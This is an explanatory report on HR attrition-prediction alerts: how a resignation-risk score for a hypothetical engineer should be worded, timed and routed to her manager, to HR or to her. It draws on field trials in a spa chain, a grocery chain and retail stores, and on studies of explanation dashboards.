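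The advice may also depend on things that should not matter. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that a model should give equivalent answers to equivalent questions, whoever asks them. If two managers describe the same situation in different words and get different suggestions, HR loses the consistency that a fixed rule provides. *BiasLab* (2026) measured which way models lean when responding to statements about workplace and HR matters, including gender and age, and recommends that employers run such tests before adopting a model. It did not test models in an actual HR process.

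A company can avoid some of these problems by letting a rule or an effect model choose the action and using the language model only to explain it. The explanation still needs checking, but a badly worded suggestion usually does less harm than a wrong one.

### A trial of lists in a spa chain

The most relevant test of which employees managers should talk to took place in a Chinese spa chain. In the latest version of the study, Hugh Xiaolong Wu, Huayu Xu and Shannon Liu report that regular conversations with managers cut monthly turnover by 1.7 percentage points, or 13% of its initial level. They also report that choosing employees at random worked better than choosing those in a low mood, who were more likely to leave. *Managerial Attention, Employee Attrition, and Productivity*, an earlier draft by Wu and Liu (2021), describes the design and results in detail.

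The trial ran from April to September 2019 in 157 stores with more than 10,000 workers. About 13% of the workers left each month, almost all of them by choice. Wu and Liu randomly divided the stores into three groups of similar size, balanced for turnover, revenue and store size. In two of the groups, middle managers received a weekly list of employees and had to talk privately with each for 15 to 20 minutes, using suggested questions about work, family and hobbies. The third group carried on as before.

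The two kinds of list differed only in how the researchers chose the names. Workers regularly answered short questions about their mood and job satisfaction in the company's app. The researchers filled the directed lists with the workers who had the lowest scores in the previous week, and used a random number generator to fill the random lists. Each list covered about a quarter of a store's workers, and no worker could have more than two of these conversations a month. Managers did not know how the names had been chosen, and workers did not know the lists existed. Managers completed over 99% of the conversations, 22,822 in all.

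The trial's public record, *Managerial Attention, Attrition, and Employee Productivity* (AEA RCT Registry, 2019), describes the same three groups and lists turnover, productivity, store performance and well-being as the main outcomes. The researchers registered the trial on 5 June, about nine weeks after the conversations began, so the record is weaker protection against choosing outcomes afterwards than one made before the start.

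These are the 2021 draft's results, compared with the stores that had no lists. The last four rows are in standard deviations, which measure how much answers normally vary between workers.

| Outcome | Directed lists | Random lists |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly turnover | 1.0 points lower (not significant) | 1.8 points lower |
| Store revenue | No change | 6.6% higher |
| Rating of managers | 0.14 higher | 0.22 higher |
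| Job satisfaction | 0.19 higher | 0.10 higher |
| Relief from stress | 0.11 higher | 0.06 higher (not significant) |
| Mental health | 0.13 higher | No change |

The turnover figures do not show that random lists work better. Only one of the two results is statistically significant, but that does not make the difference between them significant, and Wu and Liu report no test of it in the draft. Chance could easily produce the 0.8-point difference, since the standard errors of the two estimates, which measure their chance variation, are 1.2 and 0.9 points. The evidence that the conversations reduced turnover at all is stronger, especially in stores with previously high turnover, where it fell by 2.9 points.

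The revenue result is also hard to explain. Neither individual workers' sales nor the number of customers rose significantly. Wu and Liu attribute the extra revenue to savings on recruitment, training and rescheduling, but such savings reduce costs and do not directly raise revenue. Fuller staffing might raise revenue, and one manager told them that the store no longer ran short of workers, but one would expect that to bring more customers too.

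In the trial, workers in stores with directed lists were more satisfied, less stressed and in better mental health than those in stores without lists, and they rated their managers more highly. Shannon Liu warned in Rotman Insights Hub's *The case for randomizing a manager's time and attention* that acting on data about employees' stress "could actually backfire", but the trial offers little support for that if the alternative is to do nothing.

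### What employees infer from being approached

Wu and Liu's explanation is that workers judge a manager by which of them she talks to. If she only approaches those who are unhappy or performing badly, they conclude that she cares about the team's results, which her own pay depends on. If she talks to everyone, they conclude that she cares about them.

Their model has two types of manager, caring and selfish, and two types of worker, those with a lot of room for improvement and those with little. A selfish manager approaches only workers with a lot of room for improvement, while a caring one picks people at random to set herself apart. Let p be the share of managers whom workers initially believe to be caring, and X the share of workers with a lot of room for improvement. When a manager approaches one of these workers, he revises his belief that she is caring to

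pX / (pX + 1 − p)

In the draft's numerical example, p is 30% and X is 20%, so a struggling worker's belief that his manager cares falls from 30% to about 8%. For a worker who is doing well, that belief rises to 100%, because only a caring manager would have any reason to approach him.

Workers in the model also gain from the conversation itself, and those with more room for improvement gain more. With the draft's numbers, the total benefit of staying rises by 0.14 for the struggling worker and 0.42 for the one doing well, because both care a lot about what kind of manager they have. Random lists therefore do more good on average.

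The model shows that this could happen, but it assumes that workers who are doing well start out as likely to leave as everyone else. In the trial, workers with better survey scores were less likely to leave, so conversations with them could prevent fewer resignations. This matters because random lists help only by reaching workers who are doing well. A struggling worker cannot see the list, so he draws the same conclusion from a conversation whether or not his name was chosen at random.

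Wu and Liu tested the explanation with a survey of 4,031 workers in April 2020. They asked half why a manager might talk to them when they were "down or unproductive", and the other half why a manager might talk to them at random. In the first group, 47% said the manager genuinely cared about them and 27% said she cared about her own productivity. In the second, the figures were 55% and 18%. Workers also rated a manager 3.5 out of 5 when told she was concerned about productivity, and 3.9 when told she cared about them.

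These answers fit the explanation, but the differences are modest and the situations were hypothetical. The word "unproductive" also suggests a concern with performance, whereas the directed lists in the trial picked people by mood. The question behind the ratings told workers the manager's motive, so the ratings show that motives matter to workers, but not that workers guess them from the timing of a conversation. In the latest version, the researchers say only that targeting frustrated employees "may have" caused such resentment.

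Wu and Liu can rule out several other explanations. Conversations were equally frequent in both groups and of similar quality, according to assistants who graded the managers' notes. If the unpredictable conversations had felt like checks, workers on random lists might have attended more or sold more, but they did not. Managers at the stores without lists had not heard of the policy, so resentment there probably did not distort the comparison. The stores with lists did not hire noticeably different people either.

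They are less convincing on whether the directed lists picked people who had already decided to leave, as Ben might have. Among workers with low survey scores, those whose manager talked to them within two weeks of a bad score were 3.4 points less likely to leave that month. But workers who resign soon after a bad score have less time to have that conversation, which would produce the same pattern even if the conversations had no effect. If the effect is real, it is unclear why the directed lists didn't do very well, since they led to more of these timely conversations.

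Random lists also reached more people. Over six months, they would have included nearly everyone who stayed, while directed lists could keep naming the same unhappy workers. If a worker's first conversation helps more than their fifth, random lists would do better even if nobody thought about the manager's motives.

Ana's situation differs from the spa workers' in important ways. She is an engineer at a company where 12% of employees leave in a year, not in a month, and her alert comes from personnel records instead of answers about her mood. Her manager may also ignore the alert, whereas the spa managers had to hold the conversations. The trial is still a reason for her manager to talk regularly with the whole team, so that a conversation with Ana does not stand out. Wu and Liu point out that workers who know a superior required a conversation have no reason to change their opinion of the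 manager. But if Ana's manager told her that the software had prompted their conversation, she would also learn that her employer is estimating how likely she is to leave.

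## What the notification says and when it arrives

Ana's company has her risk score of 20% and two suggested actions, a career conversation and a pay review. It still has to decide whether to show these on a page her manager can open or send them in a message, and if it sends a message, what to say and when. Even a good suggestion is useless if the manager never sees it, or sees it a week after the pay budget has closed.

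Many managers do not look at the survey results they already have. According to Microsoft's *Viva Glint* (2024), a presentation on the company's employee survey product, 41% of managers report reviewing their team's results and 33% report making a plan to act on them. These figures are self-reported, so the true shares may be lower. A notification reaches managers who would never open the dashboard, but it also interrupts them.

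### From a score to a ready-made draft

The company can put more or less of the work into the message itself.

| Content | Example | What the manager still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Ana has a 20% risk of resigning within a year | Whether that is high, what is behind it, what to do |
| Reason | She has had no rise for 26 months and earns less than the median for her grade | Whether this is what bothers her, what to do |
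| Action | Talk to Ana about her career by Friday | Whether this is the right step, what to say |
| Draft | An invitation to Ana, ready to send | Whether to send it |

A score alone is hard to use because Ana's manager may not know that 12% of the company's employees resign in a year. Without that figure, 20% could look alarming or trivial. A reason is more useful because the manager can compare it with what they know about Ana. A draft saves the most time, but it also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough.

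ChangeEngine, which sells automated prompts for managers, recommends including both an action and a deadline in each prompt. One of its sample messages reads "Three late‑night senders in your team this week. Offer flexible hours?" and comes with a template for a message to the employees. The manager can act on it in a minute, but the three employees may have been working with colleagues in another time zone.

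### A letter to store managers

*Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov, 2020) provides the best evidence on what a message to managers can achieve. It reports a randomised trial in the 238 stores of a grocery chain in an eastern EU country, where about 6% of cashiers resigned each month. On 1 September 2015 the chief executive and the head of HR wrote to the managers of 60 stores. They put the cost of each resignation at €400 or more and asked managers to "do what you can" to reduce the number, in particular by talking to employees and looking after new ones. They named no employees, set no target and offered no reward.

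Another 59 managers received the same letter with material about careers in the company, 60 received only the career material, and 59 received nothing. *Making Managers Matter* (2017), an earlier draft of the study, adds that head office phoned all three groups that had received something soon afterwards, so the results reflect the call as well as the letter.

The table compares stores whose managers received only the letter with stores that received nothing. The last three rows cover 60 stores whose managers received a reminder at the end of September 2016. Half of these stores were from the group that also had the career material.

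| Period | Monthly resignations without a letter | Change with a letter |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2015 | 6.7% | 1.5 points lower |
| December to February | 7.1% | 2.3 points lower |
| March to May 2016 | 7.7% | 1.6 points lower |
| June to September 2016 | 8.5% | No significant change |
| October 2016, after the reminder | 6.1% | 2.5 points lower |
| November 2016 | 5.4% | No significant change |
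| December 2016 | 4.7% | No significant change |

The letter cut resignations by about a quarter for nine months. The figures for individual three-month periods are uncertain, but the fall over the whole nine months is very unlikely to be due to chance. The career material alone had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant, so hearing from head office was probably not enough without a request to do something about resignations.

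These managers chose whom to talk to, whereas those in the spa-chain trial had a list. When an assistant interviewed them four months later, 56% of those who had received only the letter used words such as "attention", "care" or "talk" to describe what they had done, compared with 28% of those who had received nothing. One had visited an employee with an alcohol problem at home and suggested treatment. A manager without a letter said that resignations were the workers' fault.

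In stores where a new manager took over during the nine months, the effect disappeared, presumably because the newcomer had never read the letter. Software could easily avoid this by sending open alerts to Ana's new manager whenever she changes teams. The letter's authority would be much harder to reproduce, because the chain's top executives rarely wrote to store managers, whereas an HR system can send messages every day.

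### What an alert costs in attention

The store managers did not work longer hours. According to Friebel and colleagues, those who received only the letter spent about 20 minutes more per day on personnel matters and made up for it by spending less time with customers. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on resignations because both changes are significant only at the 10% level and the researchers measured them in September 2016, after the effect on resignations had faded. Managers who received the letter with the career material showed no significant change in how they used their time, although resignations in their stores fell by a similar amount.

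If the 20-minute figure is right, each manager spent about seven extra hours a month on personnel matters. An average store had 19 cashiers and avoided roughly one resignation every three months, so each resignation avoided took about 20 hours of the manager's time. At store managers' average pay, that time cost about €115. Friebel and colleagues estimate that each resignation cost the chain €250 in staff time, so the letter was probably worthwhile.

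Sales did not change significantly. The researchers' explanation is that more experienced cashiers sold more, but managers who spent less time with customers sold less, and the two effects cancelled out. That may be true, but the trial could not have detected a small gain. In the chain's earlier data, a fall in resignations of this size went with a rise in sales of less than 1%, while the margin of error in the trial was several percent.

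Much of the saving went to the central HR department, which had fewer vacancies to fill, while the store managers put in the time. Their bonuses depended mainly on sales and on how much stock spoiled. Friebel and colleagues think the effect faded because managers noticed that nobody rewarded them for keeping staff. They found no link between a store's resignations and its manager's bonus or promotion. Ten managers from stores with the letter moved to another store. One of them was promoted and four went to smaller stores.

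But managers may also have just forgotten about the letter as other work piled up. Their immediate response to the reminder fits this better, since managers who had learned that the effort went unrewarded had little reason to start again. The second effect was also short-lived, however, which fits the researchers' explanation. Ana's company can fix forgetting with a reminder, but if managers see no benefit in keeping staff, more reminders will only lead them to ignore the system.

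If the 1,000 employees at Ana's company work in teams of eight, 204 resignation alerts a year come to fewer than two per manager, which would not overwhelm anyone on their own. But the same system can also send messages about leave, training, expiring contracts and survey results. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Converting Email From Drain to Gain* reports that emails relevant to a person's main work can improve performance, though they make the day feel busier, and that emails about secondary tasks or unrelated matters cause the real problems. Before the trial, many of the store managers did not see staff turnover as their responsibility, and a manager with that view would see a resignation alert as secondary.

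The company can also avoid sending the same alert twice. If Ana's score moves between 14% and 16% from month to month, a limit of 15% would trigger a new alert every time her score rises above it. The usual remedy is to add a second, lower limit, such as 10%, and send no new alert until her score has fallen below it.

### Before a decision or on a schedule

A message may do more if it arrives just before the manager has to act. Google's emails to managers of new employees are the best-known example. Laszlo Bock, then Google's head of HR, described them in a book in 2015. According to Process Street's *Why Google’s Onboarding Process Works 25% Better Than Everyone Else’s*, the manager received an email one day before the new employee started, with five tasks:

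- discuss the person's role and responsibilities
- match them with a colleague who could help them
- help them build a social network
- set up monthly check-ins for six months
- encourage open dialogue

EduMe, a training software company, reports that new employees became fully effective 25% faster. *The Surprising Value of Obvious Insights* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019), by the psychologist Adam Grant, says they did so a month sooner. If both figures describe the same result, new employees normally took about four months. Grant had thought the advice too obvious to be useful, until he realised that busy managers do not always do obvious things.

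Process Street attributes the improvement to the timing, but it describes no comparison group or test in which managers received the same list earlier, so the list itself may have caused the improvement. Bock later founded Humu, and in *The Humu Nudge Engine is making work better* he presents its product as a way to deliver such prompts at scale using machine learning.

*Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring* (Arslan, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence that a prompt can influence personnel decisions. The experiment took place at a telecommunications and engineering company of about 100,000 employees that wanted to hire more women and more people from abroad. The company randomly divided its roughly 7,500 managers into three groups. When applications for a vacancy were ready for review, just before managers chose whom to interview, those in two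 of the groups received an email with a link to a seven-minute video. In one video, two senior executives asked managers to consider which backgrounds and perspectives their team lacked. In the other, the same executives gave similar advice but talked about effective teams and never mentioned diversity. The third group received no email.

The main analysis covers 10,433 vacancies in the second half of 2022, including those whose managers did not watch the video. With the diversity video, the chance that a shortlist included at least one woman rose from about 25% to 28%. The chance of hiring someone from another country rose by 2.1 percentage points, a relative increase of a fifth. The video had no significant effect on the hiring of women. The researchers had not planned to analyse nationality; they had intended to study ethnicity, but the company could only provide data on nationality.

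Ericsson reports a 13% increase in women hired in what appears to be the same experiment, although the researchers do not name the company. The researchers found no significant effect on that outcome, so the 13% could easily be due to chance.

The trial does not show how much the timing contributed, because the diversity video was also specific to hiring, came from senior people and made clear what the company wanted. Good timing was probably not enough on its own, since the other video arrived at the same point and had no significant effect compared with no email. However, most differences between the two videos were not significant either. Managers who filled several vacancies received the email only for the first, yet the effect on their later hires was not significantly different. Arslan and colleagues concede that timing may matter less than they had assumed.

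If Ana's company settles pay rises once a year in February, her manager cannot act on a suggestion to review her pay that arrives in March until eleven months later. The software could send that suggestion in January, and send the suggestion to talk about her career just before their next regular meeting, when the conversation would not seem unusual. If Ana's risk of resigning is a constant 20% a year, there is about a 2% chance that she resigns within a month and an 18% chance that she resigns within eleven months. It therefore makes sense to wait a month for a good moment, but not to wait for next year's pay round.

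### Which facts to show

Some software gives no score or recommendation and instead picks out facts for the manager to consider. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, analyse this mathematically. In their model, the software sees all the facts about a case and may show at most k of them to a human, who estimates the rest and then decides. The human's conclusions depend on how they interpret the choice of facts:

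naive reader: P(other facts | the facts shown)

sophisticated reader: P(other facts | the facts shown, and that the software chose them)

Suppose the software checks ten facts about each employee, and each one is a warning sign for 10% of employees, independently of the others. It can show only one fact, and it shows a warning sign if there is one. It shows Ana's manager that her pay is normal. A sophisticated manager concludes that none of the other nine facts is a warning sign, since the software would have shown it. A naive manager treats the choice of fact as meaningless and still thinks there is a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine is a warning sign (1 − 0.9⁹).

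A naive reader assumes that everything hidden is typical, so the software should show whatever is unusual, such as Ana's 26 months without a rise. For a sophisticated reader who knows the code, the software could use its choice of fact as a signal. It might show an employee's start date to mean "underpaid" and their job title to mean "no problem". A naive reader shown the start date would learn only the date. Guo and Spiess prove that highlights designed for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones. Highlights designed for naive readers can also be far less useful to sophisticated readers than highlights designed for them.

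One recommendation is to design highlights for the naive reader. The best highlights for sophisticated readers are NP-hard to compute, which means no known method stays fast as the number of facts grows. In many cases, a simple method that adds the most informative fact at each step works well for both kinds of reader.

In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut readers' error by more than half compared with always showing the same facts. It also worked better than showing all 43 facts other than the price. This is possible because the software in the model has complete information about each case and can leave out true facts that would mislead the reader. HR software lacks this advantage with Ana, because its data does not include whether she will resign. The model also assumes that the designer and the reader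 want the same thing. A supplier that mainly wants managers to open its alerts could choose true facts that make Ana's situation look urgent.

### Felt and tested understanding

An explanation can make a manager feel better informed without improving their understanding. Kalff and Simbeck (2025) tested this in *Explained, yet misunderstood* with 410 HR managers in Germany, using a recreation of a commercial dashboard that ranks job applicants. Each manager first saw the dashboard without an explanation, then with one of three kinds of explanation: the features that mattered most, what would have to change for a different result, or the general criteria behind the ranking.

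The researchers measured felt understanding by asking participants how clear, useful and trustworthy each version seemed. All three explanations raised these ratings by 0.2 to 0.3 points on average, from about 3. The researchers tested actual understanding with five statements about the dashboard, which participants answered with "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". Random guessing would give 1.7 correct answers on average. The table shows the average number correct without and with the explanation, grouped by how participants rated their own knowledge of AI.

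| Explanation | Low knowledge | Medium knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| What would change the result | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| General criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

\* statistically significant change

The only significant improvement, from 1.98 to 3.35, is doubtful because that group started with the lowest score in the table, and Kalff and Simbeck warn that the group may have been unusual. The general criteria made everyone's answers worse, although people with medium or high knowledge liked that version better than the plain one. Some of the decline could be due to tiredness, since no group saw the plain dashboard twice. The study measured how well people understood a ranking, not the quality of hiring decisions.

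The result is still a reason to be wary of judging an alert by whether managers say they find it helpful. In Ana's case, explaining what would change her score is also risky, because her manager could easily mistake a lower score after a pay rise for evidence that a rise would keep her. A plain list of the main reasons for the score is safer, provided the company tests whether managers understand it.

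### When the manager does not respond

The company also has to decide what happens if the manager does nothing. The pay review request, for example, goes to HR unless the manager objects within five days. If managers leave half of the 204 alerts unanswered, HR receives 102 requests that no manager has considered. About two-thirds of these concern people who would stay anyway, and approving all 102 at $3,000 each would cost $306,000 a year.

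The same default is much less risky for a conversation. Booking 102 meetings at $100 of working time each would cost $10,200, and either person could cancel. Ana might wonder why the meeting was in her calendar, but her manager would at least have a chance to ask how she was.

A default also makes silence ambiguous. A manager who did not stop the request may have agreed with it, overlooked it or been on holiday. For decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, the company can instead keep the request on hold until the manager approves it, declines it or asks HR to take over.

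## Whether the suggestion goes to the line manager or to HR

So far, Ana's alert has gone to her line manager, but her company could also send it to HR or approach Ana herself. The five main routes differ in who learns that the software has flagged her and who can respond.

| Route | Who learns about Ana's alert | Who can act first | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager only | Her manager | Her manager | The manager holds it against her, or is the reason she wants to leave |
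| HR first | An HR professional, who may tell her manager | HR | HR knows little about her situation, and she may find the contact alarming |
| Both at once | Her manager and HR | Either | Each waits for the other, or both approach her |
| Group results for managers, names kept by HR | HR only | Her manager for the whole group, HR for Ana | The group result doesn't fit Ana, or her manager guesses the names |
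| Employee first | Nobody else, if the software writes to her directly | Ana | She ignores the message, or needs something only her manager or HR can give |

### The manager alone or HR first

If the alert goes only to Ana's manager, nobody else knows about it, and the manager can talk to her the same day. But a manager "can never un-know that information", as Helen Poitevin of the advisory firm Gartner told SHRM in 2020. A manager who expects Ana to leave might stop giving her interesting work, which would give her a reason to leave.

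In the same article, the analyst George LaRocque said that managers typically have no training in difficult conversations. He gave the example of a model that uses commuting time. An employee who temporarily moves in with a relative during a difficult period has a longer commute, which raises the risk score. If the manager then confronts the employee about leaving, the conversation could lead them to resign when they had not been planning to.

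Managers also receive too few alerts to learn how far to trust them. Ana's company sends 204 a year to about 125 managers, and about 35% are right. If a manager receives two, there is a 42% chance that both are false, and the manager may well ignore the third. If the alerts went to HR instead and the company has five HR professionals, each would receive about 41 a year, including about 14 correct ones, and could begin to notice which kinds are usually right.

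The retention product HR Signal sends its suggestions to HR first. According to HR Brew, a score above a set limit prompts HR to hold a "stay interview", a conversation about what would keep the employee at the company. HR can check Ana's pay and the budget before anyone discusses a rise with her, whereas her manager might promise one that HR then refuses. But HR doesn't know that Ana has been restless since her project closed, and an unexpected invitation from HR could make her think her job is at risk.

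HR can misuse the names too. Wilneida Negrón of the advocacy organisation Coworker told HR Brew that employers might lay off the people the software predicts will leave. HR professionals usually help plan layoffs, so keeping the list away from managers would not prevent this. HR Signal's customers agree not to use the product for "bias or prejudice or inequity", but its co-founder Andrew Spott admits the company can't control what they do.

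### Both at once

If the alert goes to both Ana's manager and HR, either can act when the other is away. But her manager may assume that HR is handling it, while HR assumes that her manager will talk to her first. Or both may talk to her about her career in the same week, leaving her to wonder why.

Recommendations that depend on the reader's role, like SAP's, can add to the confusion. If Ana's manager receives only the suggestion to talk to her and HR receives only the suggestion to review her pay, HR might approve a rise on the same day her manager tells her there is no money for one.

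The company can avoid most of this by making one person responsible. For example, the manager could have ten days to talk to Ana or decline, after which HR would take over. The message should show both recipients all the suggestions and who is responsible for each.

### Group results for the manager

Poitevin and LaRocque both recommend giving managers anonymous results. LaRocque argues that a manager who knows only that there is some risk in the team may reconsider their management style or the opportunities they offer everyone. This fits the spa-chain trial, where managers' conversations helped without a list of unhappy employees.

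However, the groups have to be large enough. If Ana's manager learns that two people in a team of eight are likely to leave, the manager will naturally try to guess who they are, and may suspect the wrong people. Combining teams makes guessing harder. If the managers of 60 engineers learn that the software has flagged 12 of the engineers, mostly people who have gone two years without a rise, they can ask HR to look at engineers' pay without knowing who was flagged.

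Repeated reports can still reveal who was flagged. If the number of flagged employees falls from 12 to 11 in the month when one engineer moves to another department and nothing else changes, managers can infer that the software had flagged that engineer. The company can make this harder by reporting less often or rounding the figures.

A group result also doesn't show what is bothering Ana. If the closed project is bothering her, a review of engineers' pay won't help, and HR would have to approach her directly or ask her manager to do so. Her manager would then know that her name was on the list.

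### The employee first

With the last route, the software offers Ana something without telling her manager. IBM's Blue Matching programme shows how this can work, although it does not wait for a high risk score. Employees who opt in receive a weekly message listing internal vacancies that suit their experience, pay grade and location. SHRM reports that about 50,000 employees had enrolled and 1,500 had moved to new jobs inside the company. That is about 3% of those enrolled, and nobody knows how many of the 1,500 would otherwise have left IBM.

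Ana could use such a service without telling anyone she was unhappy, and the company wouldn't have to reveal her score, which she might find more disturbing than useful. But she can't give herself a pay rise, and if she doesn't open the message, nobody else will know there was a problem. Her manager could also lose her to another team with little warning. The company might accept that, since an internal move costs it less than a resignation, but her manager would have to replace her either way.

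### If Ana's manager is the problem

Suppose Ana wants to leave because her manager takes credit for her work. If the dashboard alerts only the manager and suggests a conversation with her, she will probably say that everything is fine, because the manager also assesses her performance. The manager may then honestly record that the conversation went well, and the company will think it has dealt with the alert.

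In *People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards*, Hoffman and Tadelis (2018) used personnel data from a large technology company and found that fewer employees left managers with better people skills. To account for the possibility that good managers simply get more contented teams, they looked at what happened when new employees joined and when managers changed jobs. The company also tended to promote managers with better people skills and give them higher ratings.

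HR has a better chance of noticing the problem because it can compare teams. If the software has flagged five of the eight people in Ana's team, HR has a reason to ask why. But it should not assume that the manager is to blame, because if 204 alerts were spread at random over 125 teams of eight, one or two teams would have five or more.

Good managers can have high turnover too. William Wolf, then head of talent development at the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, told SHRM that more people left its top-rated managers than those with the second-highest rating. He didn't know why. Other employers may have wanted to hire people who had worked for the best managers, or the ratings may have rewarded results that came at the team's expense.

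Sending the alert to HR first has an obvious advantage here, but Ana still has to trust HR enough to tell the truth. If the alert went to her first, she could apply to another team without accusing anyone, although her manager would stay in the post and the next engineer might have the same problem. If the company normally sends alerts to managers, it can at least make an exception when someone in the team has complained about the manager or when an unusually large share of the team has high scores.

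### What three companies did with the scores

Hewlett-Packard, the US computer company, gave each of more than 330,000 employees a "Flight Risk" score, which only a few high-level managers received. Eric Siegel, a consultant who wrote a book on such predictions, describes the system in INFORMS's *Predictive Analytics* (2013). "The employees are not aware of this model," said Gitali Halder, who led the project.

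The 40% of employees with the highest scores included 75% of those who went on to leave. If a tenth of the staff left, fewer than one in five people in that group would have been leavers, so senior managers would have had a very long list made up mostly of people who stayed. Halder's team credited the system with helping to reduce turnover in a unit of about 300 people, from 20% in some regions to 15%, but Siegel describes no comparison group. A Wall Street Journal report, which he reproduces in *HP Piloted Program to Predict Which Workers Would Quit*, calls the system a pilot, so the restricted access may have been a precaution during a trial rather than a settled policy.

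Credit Suisse gave managers more information. In the earlier interview with SHRM, Wolf described telling them which circumstances tended to come before a resignation, such as more than four years in the same position. He didn't want a company-wide rule that moved everyone after four years, and said "the mitigation has to happen at the managerial level". According to SHRM's *Using Algorithms to Build a Better Workforce*, managers later received reports on the relative risk of their own employees and could respond with a pay rise, a promotion or training.

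The bank also approached employees without going through their managers. The New Republic's *How Big Data Can Improve People Practices and Policies*, an article Credit Suisse sponsored, describes a team of internal recruiters who offered other roles to people who might be ready for a change. Wolf said employees were "blown away" by the effort, even when they didn't want the job. The article contains no survey of employees, so this is only his impression.

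At IBM, HR acted on predictions of who would leave before software began prompting managers to do so. Diane Gherson, who became IBM's head of HR, told People Matters that many employees in India left after an uncompetitive pay round in 2009. She got money from the finance chief, and her team gave rises to people its analysis identified as likely to leave. In 2012, IBM launched a programme that compared the cost of a rise with the cost of losing the employee and recommended how much to offer, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Case Study of IBMs Use of Cognitive People Analytics*. By 2019, the software was prompting managers to "do something now so it never enters their mind", chief executive Ginni Rometty said, according to the NZ Herald.

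None of the three companies seems to have compared sending suggestions to line managers with sending them to HR. Their accounts, which come mostly from people who built or ran the systems, show which arrangements large employers have been willing to use.

### The case for managers

The main argument for sending alerts to managers is that they know things that aren't in the database. Ana's manager knows about the closed project and may be able to offer her a better one. The counterargument is that managers also miss a lot. Gherson said managers were often surprised when IBM's software predicted that someone they worked with closely might leave. She told the NZ Herald about an engineer whose three former classmates had all won promotions elsewhere in IBM. Her manager didn't know that she was comparing herself to them. After the software flagged her, she received mentoring and more demanding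 assignments, and she stayed.

Wolf made the stronger claim that Credit Suisse's model predicted departures better than managers did. He published no figures, and even if he was right, predicting that Ana will leave is different from knowing what would make her stay. Both were needed in the IBM story, where the software found a pattern across teams and someone then had to find work that suited the engineer.

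Managers can also act faster. Ana's manager can talk to her this afternoon, while an HR professional would have to read her file and arrange a meeting. But a few days rarely matter when the score covers a whole year, and HR or a budget holder has to approve a pay rise anyway. Speed matters more if Ana has an offer from another employer, but then she will probably tell her manager herself.

Another reason to start with Ana's manager is that they talk every week, so a question about her career sounds natural and her manager can follow it up. But her manager also influences her pay and promotion, which makes it risky for her to be frank. She may find it easier to tell someone in HR that she is bored, if she believes they will keep it confidential.

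Finally, the manager answers for the team's results and has to cope if Ana leaves. It seems unfair to hold managers responsible for turnover while keeping the warnings from them. But this responsibility doesn't always lead to the best decision for the company. A manager judged on this year's output may keep Ana on routine work because she is good at it, or discourage her from moving to a team where she would be happier. Friebel and colleagues found that managers face competing demands on their time, so even willing managers can't act on every alert.

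### The case for HR

HR can treat similar cases alike. A manager sees only one or two of the engineers with a claim like Ana's, and might be generous to Ana because she is the one who asked. But people with the same records may need different things. If HR offers them all a pay review because they fall into the same category, it treats them consistently but doesn't help an engineer who wants a new project.

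It isn't clear which route better protects privacy. Under either one, one person initially learns about Ana's alert. An HR professional doesn't assign her work every day and is used to handling confidential files. But five HR professionals would each hold 41 names, while 125 managers would each hold one or two, so a single leak from HR would do more damage. If HR then tells the manager, two people know about the alert instead of one.

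HR professionals also know more about employment law than managers do. They are more likely to realise that a question about Ana's family plans could be discriminatory, or that an absence in her records was sick leave. Managers can still receive the alert and get this help, for example by asking HR before any decision on pay or promotion. A short list of questions to avoid would be enough for most career conversations.

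HR's ability to see across teams is harder to replace. Only someone who can see other teams would know that the engineer's classmates had overtaken her, or that a vacancy elsewhere would suit Ana. The analytics team could put such facts in the alert, but some concern colleagues whose pay and promotions Ana's manager has no right to see.

HR is also less prone to personal favouritism. A manager might request pay reviews for friends and ignore alerts about everyone else, and HR would notice if it saw all the requests. But HR has its own interests. It has a budget to protect and usually answers to senior management, which may prefer not to hear that a successful manager drives people away. HR can also favour whole categories of employees. IBM's focus on people with scarce skills may have been sensible for the company, but it meant managers might get no prompt to help the others.

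Of the two actions suggested for Ana, the career conversation depends most on her manager's knowledge and relationship with her, while the pay review depends most on consistency. A company can therefore send the first to the manager and the second to HR, as long as suggestions can go to someone else when the manager is the problem.

### A trial of hiring by store managers

No field experiment has compared sending resignation alerts to managers with sending them to HR. The closest evidence is a twelve-month experiment on who makes hiring decisions, run in 111 stores of a Chinese retail company. Wu and Liu, who also worked on the spa-chain trial, report it in *The Trade-Offs of Letting Local Managers Make Hiring Decisions*.

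According to the trial's public record, *The Value of Delegation in Hiring* (2019), a computer randomly assigned 55 stores to the new policy and 56 to a control group. From September 2018 to August 2019, managers in the first group had full authority to hire their own staff. In the control group, headquarters HR did the hiring, and managers could recruit only when HR could not fill a vacancy in time. Because managers in the control group had this limited authority, the measured effect may be smaller than that of a complete transfer from HR. As with the spa-chain trial, Wu and Liu registered this one only after it had started, in this case nine months later.

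Sales were about 7% to 8% higher in stores where managers did the hiring. Wu and Liu found that this was because the managers recruited people who sold more and because the new recruits had a good influence on existing employees.

But the productivity of individual employees varied more, and some stores did worse than they would have with central hiring. The average can rise even as bad results become more common. Suppose, for example, that HR's recruits sell 100 items a week on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and managers' recruits sell 108, with a standard deviation of 30. If sales follow a normal distribution, about 7% of HR's recruits will sell fewer than 70 items, compared with about 10% of managers' recruits.

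Hiring by managers worked better in stores where the manager's incentives matched the company's interests, presumably because a manager who gains from higher sales has less reason to hire a friend who can't sell. It also worked better in stores with many repeat customers, whose preferences the manager would know better than headquarters, and in less busy stores, where managers had more time to choose carefully.

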